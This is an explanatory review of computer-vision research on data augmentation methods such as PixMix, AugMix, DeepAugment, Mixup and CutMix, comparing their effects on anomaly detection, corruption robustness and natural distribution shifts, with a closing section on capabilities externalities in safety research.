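The PixMix paper gives separate results for each anomaly set in only one experiment. That experiment uses a ResNet-18 and takes its normal images from Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. ImageNet replaces LSUN as one of the anomaly sets.

| Anomalies | Baseline | Outlier Exposure | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 72.2% | 93.5% | 100.0% |
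| Rademacher noise | 47.7% | 90.2% | 100.0% |
| Blobs | 41.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Textures | 66.6% | 91.4% | 80.3% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 96.6% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet | 63.0% | 86.5% | 71.5% |
| Places69 | 61.5% | 63.1% | 62.3% |
| Average of all seven | 64.2% | 89.2% | 87.6% |
| Average without the three synthetic sets | 71.9% | 85.3% | 78.4% |

PixMix raises the seven-set average by 23.4 points, almost as much as Outlier Exposure. Without the noise and blob sets, the gains are about 6.5 points for PixMix and 13.3 for Outlier Exposure. PixMix detects synthetic patterns perfectly, whereas the baseline is usually more confident on blobs than on real scenes. But a deployed classifier is more likely to encounter unfamiliar objects than random pixels.

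The AUPR changes even more when only the four sets of photographs are counted. Over all seven sets, PixMix averages 76.2% and Outlier Exposure 66.9%. Over the photographs alone, PixMix averages 58.4%, below Outlier Exposure's 67.6%.

PixMix and Outlier Exposure help least on Places69, where PixMix gains 0.8 points and Outlier Exposure gains 1.6. The 69 kinds of scene in Places69 are similar to those in Places365 but do not overlap with them, and detecting an unfamiliar kind of scene is much harder than detecting an image that is not a scene.

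The main ImageNet result could have the same weakness. PixMix raised the seven-set average by 6.0 points, which a 14-point gain on each of the three synthetic sets would be enough to produce. On Places365, it gained an average of 46 points on those three sets. PixMix's whole improvement on ImageNet could therefore come from noise and blobs, but the paper doesn't give the separate results needed to check.

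### Regularizers that help one measure and harm another

The PixMix paper cites Chun, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Evaluation on Robustness and Uncertainty of Regularization Methods*, as evidence that augmentation improves robustness but weakens anomaly detection, though their results are more varied than that. They trained a PyramidNet-200, a large convolutional network, on CIFAR-100 with many regularizers and combinations of them. The table gives a selection, and lower is better in every column. Detection error is the share of wrong decisions at the best threshold for each network, averaged over seven anomaly sets. ShakeDrop adds noise to a network's internal features.

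| Training method | Clean error | CIFAR-100-C error | Detection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 16.5% | 45.1% | 18.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 19.5% | 42.0% | 25.2% |
| Cutout | 16.5% | 51.7% | 28.7% |
| Mixup | 15.6% | 42.8% | 39.1% |
| Mixup and ShakeDrop | 14.9% | 40.6% | 22.9% |
| Mixup, ShakeDrop and label smoothing | 14.8% | 40.3% | 18.5% |
| CutMix | 14.2% | 49.8% | 11.0% |
| CutMix and ShakeDrop | 13.8% | 43.4% | 19.8% |

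Mixup and Gaussian noise fit the PixMix paper's summary, since both lower the error on corrupted images and raise the detection error. Mixup also improves clean accuracy while more than doubling the detection error, so a more accurate classifier can be a much worse anomaly detector. Compared with the baseline, CutMix improves detection but reduces robustness, and Cutout worsens both.

However, robustness can improve with little loss in anomaly detection. Adding ShakeDrop and label smoothing to Mixup gives the lowest corruption error in the comparison and brings the detection error back to within half a point of the baseline.

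### The disagreement over CutMix

Yun, Han and colleagues (2019) report in *CutMix* that the augmentation raises the average AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 87.3% to 94.4%. In the PixMix paper, CutMix lowers the AUROC on the same dataset from 77.7% to 74.4%. Chun and colleagues also report a low detection error for CutMix, but this is not independent support for the original finding, because their paper has the same six authors as *CutMix*, uses the same network and training settings, and gives detection results that match to within rounding.

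The two sides used different anomalies. Yun and colleagues used two kinds of noise and five sets of photographs, two of which they cropped to CIFAR's small size and two of which they shrank to it. The fifth, iSUN, contains scenes. These are the AUROCs, averaged within each group:

| Anomalies | Baseline | Mixup | Cutout | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped photographs (TinyImageNet, LSUN) | 87.7% | 74.0% | 85.7% | 91.4% |
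| Resized photographs (TinyImageNet, LSUN) | 85.3% | 57.9% | 83.4% | 92.8% |
| iSUN | 85.1% | 57.0% | 82.8% | 93.0% |
| Uniform and Gaussian noise | 90.0% | 12.1% | 30.0% | 99.8% |
| Average of all seven sets | 87.3% | 49.3% | 68.7% | 94.4% |

Cutout's poor result comes mostly from noise. It loses 18.6 points over all seven sets but only 2.0 over the five sets of photographs. Mixup does badly on both. Its AUROC on uniform noise is 0.8%, which means the network almost always assigns higher confidence to noise than to a real photograph.

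CutMix also gains 6.0 points on the photographs, so its advantage does not depend on noise. It gains 7.5 points on the resized versions of TinyImageNet and LSUN but only 3.7 on the cropped ones. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for anomaly detection, excludes the resized versions because obvious artifacts make detection trivial. Part of CutMix's gain may therefore come from sensitivity to resizing rather than to unfamiliar objects.

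The networks and training also differ. The PyramidNet has 26.8 million parameters and was trained for 300 epochs, while the PixMix paper trained a Wide ResNet with dropout for 100 epochs. Such differences can determine whether CutMix improves or worsens detection. In Chun and colleagues' experiments, CutMix alone cut the detection error from 18.1% to 11.0%, but CutMix with ShakeDrop raised it to 19.8%. Dropout, like ShakeDrop, adds randomness inside the network, so it might have had a similar effect in the PixMix experiment, although no one has tested this.

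### Repairing Mixup

Mixup's harm to detection has a clearer cause. Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *RegMixup*, trace it to the entropy of the network's predictions,

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln p_i$$

which is zero when one class has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. They use it as the anomaly score in place of low confidence.

Mixup usually works best for accuracy when one image strongly dominates each blend. A blend of 90% dog and 10% cat looks almost like an ordinary dog, but its label has an entropy of −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or about 0.33. Because the network is almost never trained on an unblended photograph, it learns to make less confident predictions on nearly all images. This makes anomalies harder to detect because the network's uncertainty about normal images comes to overlap with its uncertainty about anomalies. An equal drop in confidence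 on all images would leave the AUROC unchanged, since it depends only on the order of the scores.

Pinto and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of CIFAR-10 images from different classes and blended each pair in 20 steps. An ordinary network had low entropy throughout, even halfway between two classes. The Mixup network had higher entropy at almost every step, including close to the unblended images.

Their remedy, RegMixup, trains on the clean photograph as well as the blend. For a photograph $x_i$ with label $y_i$, and a blend $\bar{x}_i = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j$ with the label $\bar{y}_i$ mixed in the same proportion, the loss is

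$$\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x_i),\, y_i\big) + \eta\,\mathrm{CE}\big(p(\bar{x}_i),\, \bar{y}_i\big)$$

where CE is the ordinary classification loss and $\eta$ is usually 1. With the clean photographs present, the best blends turn out to be close to half and half. These look like nothing in the training classes, and their labels have an entropy near 0.69. The network thus learns to be certain about ordinary photographs and uncertain about strange mixtures.

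The next table gives the AUROC for a Wide ResNet, averaged over five training runs. The AugMix network here uses the consistency loss, unlike the one in the PixMix paper.

| Trained on | Anomalies | Ordinary | Mixup | RegMixup | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.6% | 83.2% | 89.6% | 89.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.0% | 87.5% | 96.7% | 91.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 86.4% | 84.0% | 90.2% | 89.0% |
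| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.1% | 78.4% | 81.3% | 81.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 79.7% | 78.7% | 89.3% | 76.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 81.0% | 80.6% | 83.1% | 80.6% |

RegMixup beats both ordinary training and Mixup in all six comparisons. It also improves robustness, raising accuracy on CIFAR-10-C to 83.1%, compared with 81.7% for Mixup and 76.6% for ordinary training.

AugMix is far more robust than RegMixup on CIFAR-10-C, with 90.0% accuracy, but its effect on anomaly detection is mixed. When the anomalies are house numbers, it does worse than ordinary training, by 4.7 points for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 points for those trained on CIFAR-100. On the other anomalies, which look more like CIFAR images, it gains slightly when trained on CIFAR-10 and hardly changes when trained on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-O, a set of anomalies for ImageNet classifiers, AugMix raises the AUROC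 only from 56.0% to 56.9% and RegMixup reaches 57.1%, none of which is much better than chance.

### Anomalies close to the training classes

The OpenOOD benchmark separates near anomalies, which are hard to tell from normal images, from far ones, which are easier. For ImageNet, the near sets are SSB-hard, taken from other ImageNet-21K categories, and NINCO, a hand-checked collection. The far sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. None of the five consists of noise or blobs. Zhang and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet and a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-200, which contains the same 200 classes as ImageNet-R. These are the AUROCs when confidence serves as the score:

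| Training method | ImageNet-200 accuracy | Near | Far | ImageNet accuracy | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.4% | 83.3% | 90.1% | 76.2% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Style transfer | 83.4% | 81.0% | 88.4% | 74.7% | 75.8% | 85.7% |
| RandAugment | 86.6% | 83.2% | 90.3% | 76.9% | 76.6% | 85.3% |
| AugMix | 87.0% | 83.5% | 90.7% | 77.6% | 77.5% | 86.7% |
| DeepAugment | 85.0% | 81.4% | 88.8% | 76.8% | 76.7% | 86.3% |
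| PixMix | 85.8% | 82.2% | 90.2% | 77.4% | 76.9% | 85.6% |
| RegMixup | 87.3% | 84.1% | 90.8% | 76.7% | 77.0% | 86.3% |

On the full ImageNet, PixMix gains 0.8 points on near anomalies and 0.4 on far ones, compared with 6.0 in the PixMix paper. Zhang and colleagues used officially released networks where possible, and their PixMix network has the same clean accuracy as the one in that paper, so the two are probably the same network. If so, nearly all of the difference comes from the choice of anomalies, and the larger gain is weak evidence of how well PixMix detects unfamiliar objects.

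On the full ImageNet, AugMix gains the most, about 1.5 points on both near and far anomalies. The full DeepAugment method gains 0.7 points on near anomalies and 1.0 on far ones. On ImageNet-200, however, DeepAugment loses 2.0 points on near anomalies and PixMix loses 1.2. These losses are unlikely to be due to chance, because the ordinary network's near AUROC varied by only about 0.1 points over three training runs.

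Near-anomaly detection on ImageNet-200 closely follows clean accuracy. Ranking the seven training methods by either measure gives the same order, except that ordinary training and RandAugment swap places. Both measures fall with DeepAugment and PixMix, which were built for robustness, and rise with AugMix and RegMixup. These differences could therefore come from changes in how well the network distinguishes the classes it was trained on, without any special effect of robustness.

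The results also depend on the detector. ASH prunes and rescales the network's internal activations before computing a score. On the full ImageNet, it raises the ordinary network's AUROC to 78.2% on near anomalies and 95.7% on far ones. With ASH, AugMix raises the near-anomaly AUROC by another 4.0 points, to 82.2%, while PixMix raises it by only 0.7 points and lowers the far-anomaly AUROC to 92.2%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that augmentation helps detection and that good detectors amplify the gain, but PixMix's result on far anomalies is an exception.

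OpenOOD also includes "full-spectrum" detection, a test in which invariance is an advantage. The normal images include corrupted photographs from ImageNet-C, renditions from ImageNet-R and newly collected photographs from ImageNet-V2, so flagging a blurred dog counts as a false alarm. A network that stays confident on blurred dogs should make fewer such errors, provided that its confidence on anomalies doesn't rise as well. Zhang and colleagues found this setting significantly harder for all current approaches, and report that augmentation helps here too. Full-spectrum detection is arguably the fairer test of a robust classifier, since the usual test doesn't measure whether it accepts unusual versions of familiar objects.

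### Detection and accuracy in newer training recipes

Anomaly detection tends to improve with accuracy only up to a certain level. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in training, using 21 detectors and eight anomaly sets. Up to the ordinary network's accuracy of 76.2%, more accurate networks tended to detect anomalies better, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above 76.2%, the correlation was close to zero, at −0.08. Most of the networks in the lower range were adversarially trained, which is consistent with the PixMix paper's finding that such networks detect anomalies poorly.

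A correlation of −0.08 is close to zero, so the study is stronger evidence against an automatic improvement in detection than for a general decline. The decline was pronounced for some detectors and absent for others. Krumpl and colleagues attribute it to aggressive regularization, naming Mixup, CutMix and a modern training recipe from the torchvision library. These methods compress the network's internal features and narrow the range of its largest logits, so normal images and anomalies overlap more. This supports Pinto and colleagues' account of Mixup and, at least for ImageNet, the PixMix paper's finding that CutMix harms detection.

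All 56 networks were trained only on ImageNet, partly to keep the anomalies out of the training data. That separation is hard to guarantee for models pretrained on web images, and the study does not establish how augmentation affects detection in such models.

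## Robustness beyond accuracy, and its limits on natural shifts

AugMix, DeepAugment and PixMix each slightly improve ResNet-50's clean accuracy on ImageNet, so part of their gain on altered images may come from better general accuracy. Effective robustness is the part of the gain that clean accuracy doesn't explain. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix greatly increases effective robustness on renditions, but augmentation adds little or none on several other natural shifts, such as photographs from another country.

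### Why the raw gap misleads

One simple measure of robustness is the gap between a network's error on shifted images and its error on clean ones. The table gives this gap for ImageNet-R, using results from Hendrycks and colleagues. The clean images come from the same 200 classes as those in ImageNet-R.

| Network and training | Clean error | ImageNet-R error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9% | 63.9% | 56.0 |
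| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% | 51.8 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% | 50.3 |
| ResNet-50 with both | 8.0% | 53.2% | 45.2 |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 25.1% | 68.6% | 43.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 7.1% | 60.7% | 53.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 6.8% | 58.7% | 51.9 |

Adversarial training gives the smallest gap between accuracy on clean photographs and accuracy on renditions, yet that network mislabels more renditions than the ordinary ResNet-50 does. A network that guessed at random would have no gap, and the adversarially trained network's gap is small only because it does so badly on clean photographs.

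Comparing accuracy on the shifted images alone has the opposite fault, since a model can come out ahead only because it started with higher accuracy. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is slightly more accurate on the shifted images, even though it loses 14 points and the first loses 5.

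### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues compare each network with the accuracy that standard models of the same clean accuracy would reach. They plot shifted accuracy against clean accuracy for models trained without any robustness method and fit a line, $\beta$. For a network $f$ with clean accuracy $\mathrm{acc}_1$ and shifted accuracy $\mathrm{acc}_2$, the effective robustness is

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

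They fit the line to the logits of the accuracies, $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, because a straight line through the accuracies themselves would eventually pass 100%.

Two standard networks are enough to show the calculation. ResNet-50 has an accuracy of 92.1% on the clean photographs and 36.1% on renditions, or logits of 2.46 and −0.57. ResNet-152 has accuracies of 93.2% and 41.3%, or logits of 2.62 and −0.35. The line through these points has a slope of about 1.36. A ResNet-50 trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix has a clean accuracy of 92.0%, at which the line predicts a logit of about −0.59 on renditions, or 35.7% accuracy. The network reaches 46.8%, so its effective robustness is about 11.1 points. Taori and colleagues fit their line to many more models and report 11.2.

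The result doesn't depend on the fit. The network trained with both methods has almost the same clean error as the ordinary one, but its error on renditions is 10.7 points lower, so higher clean accuracy cannot explain the gain.

The network trained with AugMix alone has the same clean error as the ordinary ResNet-101, 7.1%, and its error on renditions is 58.9%, compared with 60.7% for the ResNet-101. AugMix therefore beats an equally accurate standard network by only 1.8 points, although it beats the ordinary ResNet-50 by 5.0. DeepAugment keeps more of its advantage, about 4.3 of 6.1 points, when measured against the two-network line.

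A network can also have high effective robustness and still be useless. At the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy of 74.9%, the line gives about 8% accuracy on renditions, and the network reaches 31.4%. Its effective robustness is therefore about 23 points, although this stretches the line far beyond the two networks used to draw it. The network is still worse than an ordinary ResNet-50 on both tests. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, which compares a network $f'$ trained with a robustness method to the same network $f$ trained without it:

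$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

Relative robustness on ImageNet-R is −4.7 points for adversarial training and +10.7 for DeepAugment with AugMix. A useful method should score above zero on both relative and effective robustness. One adversarially trained model in the study, which also filters noise from its internal features, meets this standard too, with a relative robustness of 5.7 points and an effective robustness of 22.7 on ImageNet-R.

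### Natural shifts and the trend line

Renditions turned out to be unusual. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models, including 86 built for robustness, under 213 test conditions. They call a shift synthetic if it comes from modifying existing images, and natural if the images are unmodified. Their natural shifts include ImageNetV2, a second test set collected by much the same procedure as the first, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes.

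On these two sets, clean accuracy predicted shifted accuracy almost perfectly, with $r^2$ values of 1.00 and 0.95. Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, the main exceptions had trained on far more data, and even they gained only one or two points of effective robustness. More data didn't always help, as a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images fell slightly below the trend line. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions, and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. Taori and colleagues concluded that existing robustness methods offered little to no improvement on the natural shifts they tested.

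*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the finding to more than 3,000 models and other kinds of data. The fit had an $R^2$ of 0.997 between CIFAR-10 and a later reproduction of it, 0.984 for satellite images from later years, and 0.990 for CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog. Older methods such as nearest neighbours lay on the same line as neural networks. Training for longer, changing the settings or adding more images from the same source moved a model along the line but not off it.

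They also offer a simple theory. Suppose the images of two classes form two round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions. A shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by $\alpha$ and their spread by $\gamma$, and also displaces their centres in a random direction. For a linear classifier, the two accuracies are then related by

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1)$$

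where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit function, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which has much the same shape as the logit. If $\alpha/\gamma$ is 0.7, a clean accuracy of 90% goes with a shifted accuracy of 81.5%, and 95% goes with 87.5%. The approximation improves as the number of dimensions grows.

The theory assumes that the classifier does not depend on the random direction of the shift. Miller and colleagues point out that pretraining data may contain information about that direction, which could lift a model above the line. The same reasoning should apply to augmentation, because training images that resemble the shifted ones also carry information about the shift.

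Under some shifts, the linear relationship between original and shifted accuracy is weak or absent. For Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, the $R^2$ was only 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance (how pixels vary together) as the CIFAR images. In a test on tissue images from a new hospital, networks with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals scored from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Strong augmentation considerably reduced this spread but didn't remove it, so augmentation can affect accuracy under a natural shift.

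*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can even reverse the relationship, so that shifted accuracy falls as clean accuracy rises. High clean accuracy is therefore a good guide to shifted accuracy only on shifts where someone has checked that the trend holds.

### The reply from renditions and blurry photographs

In the DeepAugment paper, Hendrycks and colleagues responded to an early version of Taori and colleagues' study, using ImageNet-R as their main counterexample. People made its cartoons and sculptures for their own purposes, so it counts as a natural shift, and augmentation clearly helps with it. Taori and colleagues accept in the later version of their paper that the effective robustness on ImageNet-R is substantial.

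The second counterexample was Real Blurry Images, a set of 1,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. Hendrycks and colleagues found them by searching Flickr for each class name with the word "blurry" added. The table compares the error on these photographs with the average error on ImageNet-C's four artificial blurs. The clean error covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

| Network and training | Clean error | Artificial blur | Real blur |
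|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 65% | 58.7% |
| with ImageNet-21K pretraining | 22.4% | 59% | 54.8% |
| with AugMix | 22.5% | 54% | 54.4% |
| with DeepAugment | 23.3% | 55% | 54.2% |
| with both augmentations | 24.2% | 45% | 51.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 21.7% | 58% | 54.3% |

Every change that lowers the error on artificial blur also lowers it on real blur. Hendrycks and colleagues take this as evidence that ImageNet-C is a fair proxy for real-world corruptions. But the improvement is smaller on real blur, where both augmentations together reduce error by 7.0 points, compared with 20 points on artificial blur.

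The set also has only 1,000 images, which gives each error rate a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the four networks between 54% and 55% cannot be ranked. One of them is an ordinary ResNet-152, which matches AugMix and DeepAugment because it is a more accurate network. AugMix also has a lower clean error than the baseline, so general accuracy could explain much of its gain. The combination of both augmentations is better evidence that augmentation itself helps, because it has the lowest error on real blur and a slightly higher clean error than the baseline.

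Hendrycks and colleagues also question ImageNetV2 as a test, citing a later analysis of the 11 to 14 points of accuracy that models lose on it. The analysis attributes most of this loss to statistical bias in how the images were selected, and the loss was 3.6 points after correcting for the bias. If the analysis is right, a robustness method would have little accuracy to recover on ImageNetV2, and a lack of improvement there would be weaker evidence against the method.

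### Shifts on which augmentation fails

The DeepAugment paper also contains some of the clearest negative results. For the StreetView StoreFronts dataset, Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to recognize 20 kinds of business from 200,000 photographs, all taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019 with one camera system. Each additional test set differed from the training data only in the camera, the year or the country.

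| Training of ResNet-50 | Same source | Older camera | Taken in 2017 | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.2% | 28.6% | 27.7% | 56.7% |
| Style transfer | 29.9% | 31.3% | 30.2% | 59.3% |
| DeepAugment | 30.5% | 31.2% | 30.2% | 59.1% |
| AugMix | 26.6% | 28.0% | 26.5% | 55.4% |

Error barely changes with an older camera or an earlier year, but it roughly doubles in France. DeepAugment raises the French error by 2.4 points and AugMix lowers it by 1.3, and each method moves clean error in the same direction. The raw gap between French and North American error is again misleading, because DeepAugment has the smallest gap of the four, at 28.6 points, despite raising the French error. Hendrycks and colleagues note that French shops have a different architecture and design. Distorting the colours and surfaces in images of American shops does not reproduce those differences.

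DeepFashion Remixed tests whether a network still recognizes clothing when the garment's size in the picture, the viewpoint, the zoom or the occlusion changes. On the shifted images, AugMix raises the mean average precision from 55.1 to 57.3 and DeepAugment raises it to 56.3. Both gains are smaller than on ordinary images. The shifts lower the scores of all nine networks by 22.1 to 23.4 points, regardless of training method or network size. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that only performance on ordinary images seems to matter here. ImageNet-21K pretraining gives the best score on both shifted images, at 58.3, and ordinary images.

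ImageNet-A contains photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so an ordinary ResNet-50 gets only 2.2% of them right. AugMix raises this to 3.8%, DeepAugment to 3.5% and both together to 3.9%. ResNet-152 reaches 6.1% without special augmentation, and ResNet-50 with ImageNet-21K pretraining reaches 11.4%. Small gains are hard to interpret because the set was built from one network's mistakes, and a network that merely makes different mistakes will score somewhat higher. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A, while models above that level improve very quickly.

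*ImageNet-D* applies a similar selection to generated images. A diffusion model produced images of objects with unusual backgrounds, textures or materials, such as a backpack in a wheat field. The researchers kept the 4,835 images that four models all mislabelled but people could still recognize. An ordinary ResNet-50 labels 10.2% of them correctly, compared with 9.4% for DeepAugment and 8.8% for AugMix. In the same table, DeepAugment lowers the ImageNet-C mCE by 11.4 points and AugMix by 7.0. The small losses on ImageNet-D could be partly due to chance, but there is no sign that robustness to corruptions carried over to these images.

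Training on generated images improved accuracy on real photographs, but only slightly more than training on extra ImageNet data did. The researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on ImageNet together with generated images that the selection models had classified correctly. Its accuracy rose from 8.6% to 27.9% on ImageNet-D and from 21.5% to 26.1% on the real photographs in ObjectNet. Fine-tuning with extra ImageNet data instead gave 10.4% and 24.8%. The generated images had a much larger advantage on ImageNet-D, the test that most resembled them.

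### Resemblance between training images and test images

Resemblance to the test images, which helps to explain AugMix's results on ImageNet-C, may also explain this pattern. To measure it, Mintun and colleagues describe each image transformation $t$ by how it changes the features $\hat{f}$ that a separately trained network computes, averaged over a set of images:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat{f}(t(x)) - \hat{f}(x)\big]$$

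They then draw a large sample $A$ of transformations from an augmentation method and find the one closest to the average effect of a corruption $c$. This is the minimal sample distance:

$$d = \min_{a \in A}\,\big\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)] \big\rVert$$

Suppose the features are only two numbers, and motion blur changes them by (3, 4) on average. An augmentation method produces three transformations, with effects of (3, 2), (−5, 0) and (−1, 1). The first is the closest to motion blur, so the minimal sample distance is 2. The three effects average (−1, 1), which is at a distance of 5. Comparing averages would make the method look unsuited to it, even though a third of the method's images closely resemble motion blur.

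Mintun and colleagues used the same features to choose the corruptions for ImageNet-C-bar. They built 30 new corruptions, including warps, noise and colour distortions, and kept the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that an ordinary network would make about as many errors on the new set as on ImageNet-C. If an augmented network does worse on the new set, greater overall difficulty is therefore unlikely to be the reason. They also fixed the selection before looking at how any augmentation method performed.

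The table gives plain error rates for ResNet-50. The last column shows how much of each method's ImageNet-C improvement over ordinary training also appears on ImageNet-C-bar. Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise to square patches of the training images.

| Training method | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 65% |
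| Stylized ImageNet (SIN) | 52.4% | 55.8% | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 58% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix are equally good on ImageNet-C, but Patch Gaussian loses almost all of its advantage on the new corruptions. AugMix and DeepAugment keep more than half of theirs, probably because their training images are more varied. The DeepAugment rows use released networks with different training settings, so the share of the advantage they keep is approximate. Models whose robustness comes mainly from something else show no consistent decline. For instance, the Instagram-pretrained ResNeXt-101 has an error of 38.1% on ImageNet-C and 39.2% on the new corruptions.

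Averages over ten corruptions still hide large differences between them. DeepAugment and AugMix together lower the error by 31 points on single-frequency noise but by only about 2 on inverse sparkles. Leaving out two of the ten corruptions would raise AutoAugment's error to 57.3%, almost the same as ordinary training at 57.4%. Mintun and colleagues compare this to a learning problem with about ten training examples (the operations) and 15 test examples (the corruptions). They argue that with so few examples, researchers need a separate held-out set of corruptions to know whether a method generalizes.

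The PixMix paper used ImageNet-C-bar in this way and reports an error of 61.0% for its baseline, 56.5% for AugMix without its consistency loss and 44.3% for PixMix. AugMix's reduction in error is close to the one Mintun and colleagues found, and PixMix's is more than three times as large. But much of PixMix's gain comes from corruptions that overlay patterns on the photograph, as PixMix does. Mintun and colleagues ensured only that the set differed from ImageNet-C, so it can still resemble a new method's training images.

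Mintun and colleagues suggest that resemblance may also explain the conflict between Taori's and Hendrycks's results. Artificial blur looks like real blur, and DeepAugment's strange colours and surfaces have something in common with paintings and toys, but nothing in either method looks like a French street or a garment seen from another angle. This explanation is plausible, though they measured the distances only for artificial corruptions and did not test it on natural shifts.

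### The benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still report results on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, but now they compare large pretrained models. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a family of vision models pretrained on images without labels. To test classification, the researchers keep the pretrained network fixed, train a linear classifier on its output with ImageNet's labels, and evaluate it on the shifted test sets. DINOv3 has the best result of the models compared on ImageNet-C, and its results on ImageNet-R are comparable to those of other leading models. It is close behind PE, another large pretrained model, on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet.

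The same has happened on the smaller CIFAR benchmarks. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) tests pretrained models, including versions of DINOv3 with 22 million to 7 billion parameters, by training a linear classifier on clean CIFAR-10 images and evaluating it on CIFAR-10-C. This training step uses no augmentation, so any robustness the classifier shows must come from the pretrained features.

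The leading results therefore now come from pretraining, whereas in 2020 the better approach depended on the benchmark. On ImageNet-R, models with extra training data already had up to 29.1 points of effective robustness in Taori and colleagues' analysis, compared with 11.2 for DeepAugment and AugMix. On ImageNet-C, the two augmentations still beat pretraining on a billion Instagram images. Augmentation also remains part of some pretraining methods. Models in the DINO family learn by matching their outputs for differently cropped and altered views of the same image, so their robustness could come from the data, the scale or the alterations, and the benchmark scores do not separate these effects.

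ImageNet-C scores are also less informative than they used to be, because web-scale training data already contains similar images. Li and colleagues built the LAION-C benchmark to avoid this overlap, and it was still hard in 2025 for general-purpose models such as GPT-4o and Gemini.

Effective robustness has a related problem, because its trend line comes from models trained on ImageNet alone. A model trained on many paintings will lie far above that line on ImageNet-R, even if it is no better at handling unfamiliar images. Pretraining also doesn't always move a model off the line. Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 were more accurate than networks trained from scratch on both the original test and its reproduction, but followed the same trend. When the pretrained networks were applied to CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning, they followed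 a different trend, with a smaller loss of accuracy. On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, even fine-tuned networks followed a different trend from those trained from scratch. A pretrained model's effective robustness depends on its pretraining data, how it was adapted and the test used.

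## Whether this work is safety research or general model improvement

AugMix, DeepAugment and PixMix make classifiers more robust and, in most tests, slightly more accurate on ordinary images. Whether they count as safety research depends on the definition. By the criterion Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), the case for calling them safety research is strongest for the improvement on corrupted images. The case is weaker for the improvements in calibration and anomaly detection, because AutoAugment, a method built for accuracy, produces most of them too.

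### Capabilities externalities

Hendrycks and Mazeika observe that a more capable AI system can be safer, because it makes fewer mistakes, or more dangerous, because people can put it to more destructive uses. They use "general capabilities" to mean things like accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems. A capabilities externality is an increase in these that is a side effect of safety research.

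Suppose an image classifier has an accuracy of 76% and detects anomalies with an AUROC of 80%. One method raises the AUROC to 85% without changing accuracy, while another raises the AUROC to 85% and accuracy to 82%. The first method clearly improves safety. The second may have improved anomaly detection only by producing a better classifier, and its overall effect on risk is harder to judge.

Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore recommend that researchers report a method's effect on both its safety metric and a correlate of general capabilities, such as ImageNet accuracy. The method should improve safety by more than safety would have improved by default. More cautious researchers can aim for no appreciable gain in capabilities.

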